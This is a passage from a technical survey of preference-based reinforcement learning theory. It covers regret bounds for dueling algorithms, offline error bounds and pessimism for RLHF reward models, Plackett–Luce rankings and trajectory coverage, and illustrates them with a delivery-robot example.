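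Linear regression is appropriate if the evaluator prefers τ₁ with probability ½ + θ*·x. The proof assumes this linear link instead of the Bradley–Terry model. The two give similar probabilities when the trajectories' returns are close, because σ(z) is about ½ + z/4 near zero. When the returns differ by 1, the logistic curve gives 0.73 and the linear approximation gives 0.75. When they differ by 3, the logistic curve gives 0.95, but the linear approximation gives 1.25, which is not a valid probability. The linear link therefore requires a fixed limit on how much any two trajectories can differ, and it poorly describes an evaluator who finds many pairs obvious.

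Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret grows asymptotically at a rate of

|S| √(2|A|N log|A|)

where N is the number of time steps. One round takes 2H steps, so in terms of rounds the rate is of the order of |S|√(|A|HT log|A|). This is Bayesian regret, an average over environments drawn from the learner's initial distributions, and not a promise about each environment.

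The proof first shows that the learner never permanently stops visiting any state-action pair. If it did, it would remain uncertain about that pair's reward, and eventually it would sample a reward high enough to make it return. The sampled dynamics and rewards therefore converge to their true values, and both policies converge to the optimal one.

To get a regret rate, Novoseller and colleagues hold the distribution of one policy fixed and study the other through its information ratio, which is the squared expected loss in a round divided by the information that the round yields about which policy is best. If the ratio is small, the expected loss can be large only in rounds that yield a lot of information. In the limit the ratio is at most |S||A|/2. There are |A|^(|S|H) deterministic policies, so identifying the best one takes at most |S|H log|A| units of information. The regret of one policy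 is at most the square root of the product of these two bounds and the number of rounds. Doubling this gives a bound for both policies together.

The bound on the ratio depends on the linear link, which makes the expected answer to a comparison a dot product between expected rewards and average visit counts, which have only |S||A| entries. With the logistic link, the expected answer depends on the whole distribution of trajectories, not just the average visit counts. Novoseller and colleagues left other links to future work. Their result also does not give the number of rounds after which the rate applies, because the argument relies on the learner having nearly learned the dynamics. They consider this reasonable, since the learner observes transitions directly and should learn them much faster than rewards.

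### Experiments beyond the proof

Most of the experiments used evaluators that the theorem doesn't cover. Novoseller and colleagues simulated evaluators with logistic noise at four temperatures and with linear noise. They tested three environments. The first, RiverSwim, has six states and two actions, and a small reward that is easy to find can draw the learner away from a larger one. The second was a set of random decision processes with ten states and five actions. The third was Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They ran every algorithm 100 times.

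Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based method that explores by taking random actions. It was competitive with a posterior-sampling algorithm that receives the true reward at every step, whose performance should be an upper limit on what can be achieved with comparisons. In RiverSwim, most versions did better at temperature 1 than at 0.001, where the evaluator rarely makes mistakes. Novoseller and colleagues explain that nearly noiseless answers make it harder to escape the small reward.

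The width β used in the theorem made the learner explore too much, so the simulations used a standard Bayesian regression without it. Two other reward models, based on Gaussian processes, often did best, although they have no complete regret proof. These results show that the sampling scheme tolerates logistic noise in small environments, but they don't prove that the guarantee holds under that noise.

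### A finite number of comparisons without a choice formula

Xu and colleagues object that the convergence behind the asymptotic rate could take time exponential in the horizon, and they gave the first finite-time analysis. They keep a hidden reward for every step but use no features and no formula for choice probabilities. They assume that, from any state, a policy with a higher value than another wins more than half of their comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in value. Their algorithm starts with the last step and works backwards. In each state it compares the available actions, following the policy it has already chosen for the later steps, and keeps the winner. To reach a state, it trains on an artificial reward of 1 for arriving there. If values lie between 0 and 1, and a policy beats a much worse one at least as often as it beats a slightly worse one, the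 algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ, using on the order of H²|S||A| log(|S|/δ)/ε² comparisons. Any algorithm needs about |S||A|/ε², so this bound can be improved by at most a factor of H², up to logarithms. With small budgets on two simulated tasks, the algorithm found better policies than Dueling Posterior Sampling, though the latter is designed to limit regret rather than to find a good policy within a fixed budget. The assumption about values and wins is also restrictive, since the two policies with values 2.2 and 2 violate it even though each comparison between their runs follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

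### Dueling RL

Pacchiano and colleagues returned to regret and bounded it for a finite number of rounds under the Bradley–Terry model itself. They also allowed features that need not be sums over steps. The learner knows a map Φ from whole trajectories to d numbers, and the return is θ*·Φ(τ). For example, the designer of the delivery robot could add a third feature, equal to 1 if a run contains two or more near-collisions, and the evaluator's choices would determine its weight. The return could then treat a second near-collision as far worse than the first.

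Suppose first that the learner knows the dynamics. It can then calculate Φ(π), the average trajectory features of any policy π, without running it. What it has to learn is θ*, and it begins each round with a maximum likelihood estimate that includes a penalty of (λ/2)|θ|² on long vectors. This estimate can still be longer than B, the known limit on the length of θ*. The learner therefore projects it back. For every θ, define

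g(θ) = Σ σ(θ·x) x + λθ

which adds up the feature differences, weighted by the choice probabilities that θ predicts. The projected estimate θ̂ is the vector of length at most B whose g is closest to that of the maximum likelihood estimate. Distance here depends on the data: the learner measures it with the inverse of V = κλI + Σ x xᵀ, so a mismatch counts for less in directions where it has many comparisons. The number κ is 1/γ, the reciprocal of the smallest slope of σ over the possible gaps in return.

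Around θ̂ the learner draws a confidence set, made up of every θ for which

√( (θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ) ≤ 2κβ

The radius β grows with √d and the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains θ* in every round. The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions the comparisons cover well and wide in the others.

The learner uses this uncertainty to select its two policies. It discards any policy that another policy beats by a margin larger than the uncertainty. From the remaining policies, it picks the pair whose average features differ most in the poorly known directions.

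Under this rule, every loss comes with information, which comparisons had seemed to prevent. The best policy π* is, with high probability, among the candidates, so the learner could have paired it with π¹ₜ. Since the learner chose the most uncertain pair available, the comparison of π¹ₜ with π²ₜ must be at least as uncertain as that of π* with π¹ₜ. Because π¹ₜ is still a candidate, its loss is at most a multiple of the uncertainty in the chosen comparison, and making that comparison reduces the uncertainty. Summed over T rounds, the uncertainties are at most about √(dT), up to logarithms. A further term in the bound covers the difference between a policy's average features and those of the single run that the evaluator sees.

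For known dynamics, Pacchiano and colleagues summarize the result as regret of at most

Õ( B H d log(T/δ) √T )

Here T is the number of rounds, d the number of trajectory features, δ the allowed probability of failure and B the limit on the length of θ*. (Their paper's symbol for this limit is S, which is easy to mistake for the number of states.) The horizon H enters through the length of Φ(τ), which is at most HL if the features add up over steps. Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The numbers of states and actions don't appear because the learner doesn't have to learn the dynamics.

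The summary treats κ as a constant, but the full theorem contains a term of order κd√T, and *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes the bound as Õ(κd√T). If the largest possible gap in returns is 5, κ is about 150, and if it is 10, κ is about 22,000. Long trajectories easily produce gaps of this size, so the bound can be too loose to be useful for a realistic number of rounds.

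If the dynamics are unknown, the learner estimates them from the transitions it has seen and calculates average features in the estimated model. It adds a bonus for state-action pairs that it has rarely visited, which shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. The bonus keeps policies from being discarded too early and also steers the learner towards unfamiliar transitions. The theorem for this case bounds the regret by

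Õ( κd√T + H²√(|S||A|dT) + H^{3/2}|S|√(|A|dT) )

with B and the limit on the length of Φ(τ) among the hidden constants. The first term is the cost of learning the reward and the other two come from learning the dynamics. The abstract of the paper gives a smaller bound, Õ((√d + H² + |S|)√(dT) + √(|S||A|HT)), but the theorem proves only the larger one.

### Policies that need a memory

When rewards add up over steps, earlier steps contribute a fixed amount to the return, so the best action depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. Without additivity, earlier steps can change the value of the next action, so a policy may need to take the history into account.

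Suppose the delivery robot reaches its last street, where a shortcut gains three blocks of progress but always causes a near-collision. Each block adds 1 to the run's score, the first near-collision subtracts 2, and the second subtracts 10. The shortcut is therefore worth 3 − 2 = 1 if the run has had no near-collision and 3 − 10 = −7 if it has had one. The robot is on the same street in the same traffic in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the current state must treat them alike. If half of all runs reach this street after a near-collision, always taking the shortcut averages −3, so the best such policy never takes it and gains 0. A policy that also depends on the run's history can take the shortcut only when there has been no earlier near-collision, which averages 0.5.

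In this case the designer could add the number of near-collisions to the state. But for an arbitrary Φ, the state might have to contain the whole history. Even RiverSwim, with six states and two actions, has about 31 billion possible histories by the tenth step, and a deterministic policy has to specify an action for each. Pacchiano and colleagues argue that most of these policies are irrelevant, because the learner only needs those that are optimal for some θ, and a d-dimensional ball of parameters generates a much more manageable set.

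It is less clear how far their proofs support this. The proof for known dynamics doesn't count policies, so memory causes no difficulty there. The proof for unknown dynamics bounds the errors for all policies at once by counting |A|^|S| of them, which is the number of rules that assign one action to each state without using memory. The second bound therefore doesn't clearly cover the policies that the more general features require. The algorithm also has to search over pairs of policies, and the paper gives no efficient method for doing so and reports no experiments. Dueling Posterior Sampling, by contrast, needs only two ordinary planning computations per round.

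### The two regret results side by side

The table compares the two results on the six assumptions of the classical theory.

| Assumption | Dueling Posterior Sampling | Dueling RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The learner records the true states | Kept | Kept |
| 2. The evaluator judges the same states | Kept | Kept |
| 3. Known features; reward linear and additive | Kept, with visit counts as features | Known features and linear reward, but not additive |
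| 4. Bradley–Terry labels with one temperature | Linear link in the proof | Kept |
| 5. Bounded features and parameters | Kept, with gaps small enough for a linear link | Kept, for trajectory features |
| 6. Coverage in the data | Exploration takes its place | Exploration takes its place |

The logistic link allows large gaps in return, which the linear link rules out, but the guarantee weakens as the gaps grow because it depends on κ.

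The two algorithms also explore differently. In the consistency proof for Dueling Posterior Sampling, the learner visits every state-action pair repeatedly, so it eventually learns the whole reward. Dueling RL compares only policies that could still be the best, and it can stop exploring a direction of θ once that direction no longer affects the choice between them.

Both algorithms need a finite list of states if the dynamics are unknown, and so does the algorithm of Xu and colleagues. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) notes that bounds that grow with the number of states and actions are of little use when the state space is extremely large, as it would be for a robot with a camera.

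## Error bounds for a fixed set of comparisons, 2023

Chatbot developers usually gather responses from existing models, pay people to rank them, and fit a reward to the rankings before they train the chatbot. If the rankings cover the wrong cases, the learner can't get new ones. Zhu and colleagues analysed this offline setting, with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained this way in 2022, as their main example. They bounded the error of the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward after n comparisons, and then the loss of a policy trained on that estimate. The bounds depend on the number of features d and not on the number of states, so a huge state space doesn't weaken them as long as the designer knows the features. For a language model, the features could come from a pretrained network with its last layer removed. The analysis treats them as fixed, although in InstructGPT they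 can change while the reward is being learned.

In the simplest case, the evaluator compares two actions in the same state. The horizon is then H = 1, and the feature difference is x = φ(s,a₁) − φ(s,a₂).

### Curvature and noise

The compared pairs are fixed, so only the labels are random. The average loss ℓ(θ) is the negative log-likelihood divided by n, and the estimate θ̂ minimizes it over all θ with norm at most B. Randomness in the labels usually gives the loss a nonzero gradient at the true parameter θ*, which moves the minimum away from θ*. The distance it moves depends on the size of that gradient and on how sharply the loss curves upwards around θ*.

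Differentiating twice gives the curvature:

∇²ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σ σ′(θ·x) x xᵀ

Here σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is the slope of the logistic function. The curvature does not depend on the labels. If the slope is at least γ for every recorded pair and every permitted θ, the curvature along a direction v is at least γ vᵀΣv, where Σ is the comparison covariance. The loss curves only in directions that the comparisons cover.

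The tilt is the gradient at the true parameter:

∇ℓ(θ*) = −(1/n) Σ (y − σ(θ*·x)) x

Each bracket is the difference between a label and its probability, so it averages zero, and the gradient is a mean of n independent errors. To measure it, write |v|_Σ for √(vᵀΣv), and |v|_Σ⁻¹ for the same expression with the inverse of Σ. The inverse gives more weight to directions with few comparisons, which exactly offsets the smaller gradients there. A yes-or-no label has variance of at most 1/4, so each of the d directions contributes at most 1/(4n) to the expected squared length of the gradient. The total is at most d/(4n). A concentration inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared length is at most C(d + log(1/δ))/n. (C stands for a numerical constant, which may change from one formula to the next.)

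Now let Δ = θ̂ − θ*. Since θ̂ minimizes the loss, ℓ(θ̂) is no larger than ℓ(θ*). The curvature, however, makes ℓ(θ̂) at least ℓ(θ*) + ∇ℓ(θ*)·Δ + (γ/2)|Δ|²_Σ. Both can hold only if

(γ/2) |Δ|²_Σ ≤ −∇ℓ(θ*)·Δ ≤ |∇ℓ(θ*)|_Σ⁻¹ |Δ|_Σ

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by |Δ|_Σ and inserting the bound on the gradient gives

|θ̂ − θ*|_Σ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) )

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. Halving γ doubles the bound, so the learner then needs four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

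If the comparisons leave some direction uncovered, Σ has no inverse. Zhu and colleagues therefore replace Σ with Σ + λI for a small λ > 0. This adds λB² under the square root, because two parameter vectors of length at most B can be up to 2B apart. Setting λ to (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n) makes the new term as large as the old one, so the rate stays the same.

The proof follows the structure of one in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), where every item has its own score. In that setting Σ is, up to scale, the Laplacian of the comparison graph, a matrix that records how often each pair of items was compared. Shah and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the error that depend on the Laplacian's eigenvalues. Zhu and colleagues allow arbitrary features, so items can share parameters.

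### What the norm hides

The quantity |θ̂ − θ*|_Σ is the root-mean-square error of the predicted gaps in return over the recorded pairs. A small value means the estimate is accurate for comparisons like those in the data, but it can still be badly wrong for others.

In the delivery robot example, θ* = (1, −2). Suppose that x = (1, 1) in all n comparisons except one, where x = (1, 0), and that the learner estimates θ* as (−3, 2), a reward that makes the robot seek near-collisions. This estimate predicts the correct gap of −1 for the common pair, but for the rare pair it predicts −3 when the true gap is 1, an error of 4. The root-mean-square error is therefore 4/√n, which falls from 0.4 after 100 comparisons to 0.04 after 10,000, even though the estimate is equally wrong in both cases. The bound also shrinks like 1/√n, so more comparisons of the common pair may never rule this reward out.

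To learn something about policies, take two of them and let z be the difference between their average trajectory features. The error in the estimated difference in value is z·Δ, and by Cauchy–Schwarz it is at most

|z|_Σ⁻¹ |Δ|_Σ

The factor |z|_Σ⁻¹ measures coverage. In the robot data, it is about 1 for z = (1, 1) and exactly √n for z = (1, 0), which represents two policies that differ by one block of progress. For those two policies, the factor cancels the 1/√n in the bound, so the guarantee does not improve with n.

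### From single actions to trajectories

For trajectories, x becomes Φ(τ₁) − Φ(τ₂), and the derivation goes through unchanged. (Both trajectories start from the same state, although Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend easily to comparisons across different states.) The important change is in γ. With every φ(s,a) no longer than L and θ no longer than B, the gap θ·x lies between −2HLB and 2HLB. The logistic function is flattest at the ends of this range, where its slope is

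γ = 1 / (2 + exp(2HLB) + exp(−2HLB))

In the table, L = B = 1. The last column gives the number of comparisons, relative to H = 1, needed to keep the same bound on |θ̂ − θ*|_Σ.

| Horizon H | Largest gap in return | γ | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 million |
| 10 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |

The statement of the trajectory result, Lemma 5.1, does not show this growth because it omits the term exp(2HLB) from the denominator and gives the constant as 1/(2 + exp(−2HLB)). By that formula, γ would rise towards 1/2 as the horizon lengthens, and longer trajectories would not weaken the error bound. The formula cannot be right, because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4. The proof in the appendix has the full expression. The lemma for single actions contains a smaller error, with LB where its proof uses 2LB.

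The exponential growth comes from allowing the gap in return to grow with the horizon. If instead the returns of any two trajectories differ by at most G under every permitted θ, then γ is 1/(2 + exp(G) + exp(−G)), which does not depend on H. With G = 2, γ is 0.105 for trajectories of any length. The condition has to hold for every permitted θ, not just θ*, because the proof requires curvature everywhere between θ* and the estimate.

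A designer could obtain such a limit by averaging the features over a run instead of summing them. If B stays the same, this amounts to a temperature of H, so an evaluator comparing 100-step runs would be a hundred times less sensitive to a given difference in return than one comparing single steps. Whether people behave this way is an empirical question.

Another option is to choose the pairs more carefully, since the proof only needs the slope at recorded pairs. Pairing runs with similar features keeps the gaps small and makes γ larger, but it also shrinks Σ. With a single feature, B = 1 and every pair differing by D, the bound on the error in θ is proportional to 1/(γD√n). The factor 1/(γD) is about 40 for D = 0.1, 5 for D = 2 and 2,200 for D = 10. It is large when the two runs are almost identical because the answers are mostly noise, and large when they are very unequal because the evaluator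 nearly always gives the same answer, which reveals little about the size of the gap.

The bound uses the smallest slope for every pair, so a few very unequal pairs can make it loose even if thousands of others are informative. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, attribute the exponential dependence in bounds of this kind to loose analysis.

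### A good fit and a bad policy

A policy trained on an estimated reward favors the actions with the highest estimates, and those estimates are often too high. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with one state and four actions in which such a policy fails no matter how many comparisons the learner has. The true parameter is θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). No action uses the third feature, and its weight only makes the weights sum to zero.

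| Action | Features | True reward | Estimated reward after an unlucky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The evaluator compares a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 of the comparisons, and a₂ with a₃ in the remaining one. The feature difference in the repeated comparison is (0, 1, 0), so the estimate of the second weight becomes more accurate as n grows. The estimate of the first weight depends on the single comparison of a₂ with a₃. The worse action, a₂, wins that comparison with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. If it does, the likelihood increases with the first weight, so the estimate of this weight is as large as the length limit B = 2 allows.

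For large n, the estimate is then about (1.36, 0.1, −1.46), which gives the last column of the table. The learner picks a₁ instead of a₄ and loses 1. Yet the estimate's error in the Σ norm is about 2.36/√n, which is 0.11 after 500 comparisons and tends to zero as n grows.

Zhu and colleagues bound the expected loss by multiplying three numbers: a probability of at least 0.26 that a₂ wins, a probability of at least 0.5 that the other comparisons are not too one-sided, and a loss of at least 1. The product is 0.13, and they state the result as a loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The factor of 0.5 is lower than it needs to be. It allows for data in which a₁ beats a₂ so often that the length limit forces the first weight below zero, but such data are rare at every n, so the expected loss is at least 0.26.

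The best action, a₄, never appears in the data. The learner can still judge it against a₃, because the two differ by (0, 1, 0), just as a₁ and a₂ do. But the data contain no information about the first weight. If even 1% of the comparisons were between a₂ and a₃, the estimate would converge to the right values for both weights and the learner would eventually pick a₄. The example shows that more data need not help if the additional comparisons give no information about the first weight.

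In simulations of this example, Zhu and colleagues varied n from 10 to 500 and repeated each setting 100 times. The estimate converged in the Σ norm, but the policy based on it did not improve. They connect this to a pattern that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton observed in language models in 2022, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as training against a learned reward continues.

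### Choosing by the worst case

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is pessimism. The learner considers every reward parameter consistent with the data and picks the policy whose worst-case value is highest. Its confidence set contains all θ of length at most B for which

|θ − θ̂|_(Σ+λI) ≤ f, where f = C √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² )

By the likelihood bound, this set contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ. For a policy π, let z be its average features minus a fixed reference vector v. The lowest value of θ·z over the ellipsoid around θ̂ is

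V̂(π) = θ̂·z − f |z|_(Σ+λI)⁻¹

which is the estimated value minus a penalty for poor coverage.

In the four-action example, take v = 0 and λ = 0. The penalty on a₄ is about f, which shrinks like 1/√n. The penalties on a₁ and a₂ are about f√n, which doesn't shrink. For the confidence set to include θ* after the unlucky answer, f√n has to be at least 2.36, so the worst-case reward of a₁ is at most 1.46 − 2.36 = −0.9. Action a₃ has a worst-case reward of 0. A pessimistic learner with few comparisons therefore picks a₃, for a loss of only 0.1, and switches to a₄ once f falls below about 0.1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the learner's loss is at most C log(1/δ)/√n, and in their simulations the loss tended to zero. The simulations confirm the theory on a problem designed to separate the two methods, but they don't show how often ordinary datasets resemble it.

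Pessimism works because it makes one kind of error harmless. Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes V̂, and measure all true values relative to v. The loss splits into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most zero, since π̂ maximizes V̂. The last one is also at most zero if the confidence set contains θ*, because a worst-case value can't exceed the true value. That leaves the first bracket, the amount by which the learner underrates the best policy. It is at most twice the penalty on that policy, so

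V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2f |z*|_(Σ+λI)⁻¹

where z* is z for the best policy. A learner that trusts its point estimate can be misled by any policy it overrates, so it needs data about all of them. The pessimistic learner only needs data about π*. Assumption 6, coverage, thus becomes a number in the bound. The inequality also holds with any other policy in place of π*, so the learner does nearly as well as the best of the policies that the data cover well.

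No algorithm can do much better in terms of d, n and coverage. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n large enough, every algorithm loses at least CΛ√(d/n) on some problem where the coverage term for the best policy is at most Λ. Their hard problems have d/3 states with three actions each. In each state, one action is either slightly better or slightly worse than another, independently of the other states, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve that action. There are therefore about 6n/(dΛ²) relevant comparisons per state, too few to detect a difference of order Λ√(d/n).

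Zhu and colleagues call the pessimistic method optimal up to constant factors, but the claim treats γ as a constant. The hard problems consist of single actions with small rewards, so they don't show whether the exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable.

### The reference vector

Subtracting v from every policy's features lowers all values by the same amount, θ*·v, so the true order of the policies doesn't change. The subtraction matters because comparisons measure only differences between features, while the penalty applies to the features themselves. In the earlier example, the choice between the actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) doesn't depend on the first weight. With v = 0 and λ = 0.01, the coverage term for the first action is still about 10, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks. Setting v = (1, 0) reduces the term to about 1.

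As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. This can fail, as in their four-action example, where action a₂ appears in every comparison and the rule therefore sets v = (1, 0, 0). The table gives the approximate penalties for large n.

| Action | Penalty with v = (0, 0, 0) | Penalty with v = (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | f√n | f |
| a₂ | f√n | 0 |
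| a₃ | 0 | f√n |
| a₄ | f | f√n |

With the second choice of v, the large penalties fall on the two good actions. The learner picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 regardless of the result of the single comparison between a₂ and a₃, so it does worse than the plain maximum likelihood policy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the coverage term for a₄ relative to a₂ is about √n, which makes the bound too large to guarantee anything. The zero vector works because it equals the feature vector of a₃, and a₄ differs from a₃ only in a well-covered direction. In a real problem, the designer has to choose v without knowing which policy is best.

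### What the policy result requires

For trajectories, z is the policy's average trajectory features minus Hv. The learner can estimate θ without the dynamics, because the recorded runs already contain the features. But calculating the penalty for a new policy requires knowing how often that policy would visit each state, so the policy guarantee for trajectories, Theorem 5.2, assumes known dynamics. The penalty also depends on the average features of the whole run and is not a sum over steps, so the learner can't subtract it from the reward and run an ordinary planning algorithm.

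Pessimism is harder to apply when the evaluator compares single actions by their long-term consequences. Zhu and colleagues consider an evaluator who judges each action by the return from taking it and then following the best policy. If this return is linear in known features, the likelihood bound still holds. However, a pessimistic learner needs a lower bound on the return under every policy it might follow, and the evaluator's choices give information only about the return under the best policy. If the comparisons cover all feature directions well, the learner can act on the estimate directly, without pessimism.

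Zhu and colleagues also extend the likelihood bound to smooth rewards that are non-linear in θ. The bound then has an extra term that depends on how strongly the reward curves as θ changes and does not vanish as n grows. They leave open how to remove this term. For neural networks, they point to offline reinforcement learning algorithms that approximate pessimism, including the method of Shin, Dragan and Brown.

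Training methods for language models often already include some precaution, such as InstructGPT's penalty for moving the new policy away from the original one, which keeps it close to the kinds of text that the data cover. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a theoretical reason for such penalties. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with a penalty of this kind, the learner can use the plain maximum likelihood estimate without pessimism.

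Their learner maximizes the average reward minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from those of a reference policy π₀. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy multiplies each of π₀'s probabilities by a factor between exp(−η) and exp(η). Overestimating the reward of an action that π₀ rarely takes therefore can't make it more than exp(η) times as likely, and data that cover π₀ also cover the learned policy to some extent. The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best penalized value is proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in the bound of Zhu and colleagues.

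The number of comparisons the theorem requires is also proportional to 6η exp(2η + 1), which is about 120 for η = 1 and 1.8 million for η = 5, so the theorem is weak when the penalty is light. The value being bounded includes the penalty, so a policy with a nearly optimal value may still have a much lower return than π*. The data must also contain every action that π₀ might take. In the four-action example, a reference policy that sometimes took a₄ would make the bound infinite because a₄ never appears in a comparison, even though its reward relative to a₃ can be inferred from the features.

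One can also correct the data instead of the policy. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes a method that alternates between updating the reward model and replacing the evaluator's yes-or-no labels with the model's predicted probabilities. Rare pairs have little influence on the model before their labels soften, so their rewards hardly move. In the four-action example, this would keep one unlucky answer from pushing the first weight to its limit.

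### Rankings of more than two items

InstructGPT's evaluators ranked several responses at a time. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to such rankings by treating each one as a series of choices, in which the evaluator picks the best of all K items, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an item is proportional to the exponential of its return.

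Suppose the delivery robot produces three runs with returns 2, 1 and 0. An evaluator ranks them in the correct order with probability

e²/(e² + e + 1) × e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49

A learner can maximize this full likelihood directly or, as InstructGPT's developers did, split the ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate Bradley–Terry comparisons. For the three runs, splitting gives 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88 ≈ 0.47. This isn't the true probability of the ranking, because the pairs are not independent. If the evaluator ranks the first run above the second and the second above the third, the first must also rank above the third. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which applies the Plackett–Luce model to ranked segments of robot behaviour, also notes that splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking.

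Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to θ* and lead to good policies when combined with pessimism. Their bound for the full likelihood is worse by a factor of about K², which they attribute to a loose analysis. When n is large, the full-likelihood estimate has the smaller variance. They assume that K is small because people find it hard to compare many items at once, and cite a recommendation to use no more than seven.

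The experiment testing this used K = 4 and K = 9, again with n from 10 to 500, and drew the features and the true parameter from a three-dimensional Gaussian. The full likelihood gave smaller errors than splitting, and its advantage was larger for K = 9. The rankings were all generated from the Plackett–Luce model, which favours the full likelihood because that method assumes this model.

The advantage doesn't carry over to every algorithm. Lee and colleagues studied a learner that chooses which items the evaluator ranks and updates its estimate with single gradient steps instead of maximizing the likelihood. In their experiments, splitting rankings into pairs was faster to compute and performed better. They also proved that such a learner's loss falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items ranked in each round. Earlier bounds stayed the same or got worse as rankings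 grew longer.

A demonstration can be treated as an extreme case of a ranking. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way to infer a reward from an expert's behaviour, assumes that the expert picks one of all the possible trajectories from the starting state, with probability proportional to the exponential of its return. Zhu and colleagues use this connection to prove the first bound on the number of demonstrations the method needs in environments without randomness. The error bound is proportional to the number of possible trajectories. With two actions at each of ten steps, there can be as many as 1,024 trajectories.

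## Exploration, unknown dynamics and richer reward classes, 2022 to 2026

The pessimistic learner of Zhu and colleagues needs known features, known dynamics and an ellipsoid of plausible weight vectors. A neural network that scores a whole delivery run has no fixed feature vector, so there is no comparison covariance to compute and no ellipsoid to draw. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build the set of plausible rewards directly from the likelihood, which works for almost any class of reward functions. Their learner starts with a class of candidates, each of which gives every whole trajectory a return between 0 and r_max. It then takes three steps:

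1. Find the candidate r̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable.
2. Keep every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of r̂'s.
3. Choose the policy whose average return exceeds that of some reference runs by the most, judging each policy by whichever remaining candidate is least favourable to it.

The reference runs serve the same purpose as Zhu and colleagues' reference vector v, which the designer had to guess. Zhan and colleagues recommend using recorded runs, for instance the second run of every pair. The policy that produced those runs has a lead of zero over itself under every candidate, so the learner's choice is, with high probability, at least as good as the recorded behaviour. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how good that behaviour was. In the four-action example, nearly all the comparisons were against a₂, the worst action, which any choice would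 match or beat.

### Trajectory coverage

For a candidate r, let e_r(τ₁,τ₂) be the true gap in return between two runs minus the gap that r predicts. Zhan and colleagues measure coverage by

C_r = max over r of E_target[e_r] / √(E_data[e_r²])

The average on top pairs a run of the policy the learner wants to match with a reference run, and the one below uses recorded pairs. (If the maximum is negative, the coefficient is zero.) C_r is large if some candidate can be badly wrong about the target policy while fitting the data well. With linear rewards it is at most |z|_Σ⁻¹, the coverage term of Zhu and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner falls short of the target policy by at most

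C · C_r · κ √( log(𝒩/δ) / n )

where κ is 1/γ, as in Dueling RL, and 𝒩 is the number of functions it takes to approximate every candidate's choice probabilities to within 1/n. For linear rewards log 𝒩 is about d, up to a logarithm, so the bound agrees with the earlier one.

C_r is hard to calculate for a neural network, but it is at most the square root of a simpler quantity, C_tr, which is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward at every step, can use C_st instead, the largest such ratio for a single state and action at a given step. C_tr can be much larger than C_st. If the recorded robot flips a coin between two actions at each of ten steps, and the best policy always takes the first, C_st is 2 and C_tr is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

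Zhan and colleagues prove that C_st is not enough for trajectory comparisons, even if the reward adds up over steps. Their construction can be adapted to the delivery robot. Suppose each run ends with two junctions, where the robot takes either the street or the alley. Every recorded run takes the alley at exactly one junction, equally often the first and the second. One possible reward gives a point for each street and nothing for an alley, and another does the reverse. Every recorded run has a return of 1 under both, so each comparison is 50/50 and no amount of data can tell the rewards apart. But the best run takes two streets under one reward and two alleys under the other, for a return of 2. Any policy's shortfalls from the best return under the two rewards add up to 2, so it must lose at least 1 under one of them.

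Each action appears at each junction in half the recorded runs, so C_st is 2. C_tr is infinite because neither of the best runs was recorded. Zhan and colleagues also state that C_tr can equal C^H when C_st is C, though the examples in their proof make C_tr infinite. Another lower bound shows that, for large n, any learner's loss can be of order √((C_tr − 1)/n), so their guarantee's dependence on C_tr is close to the best possible.

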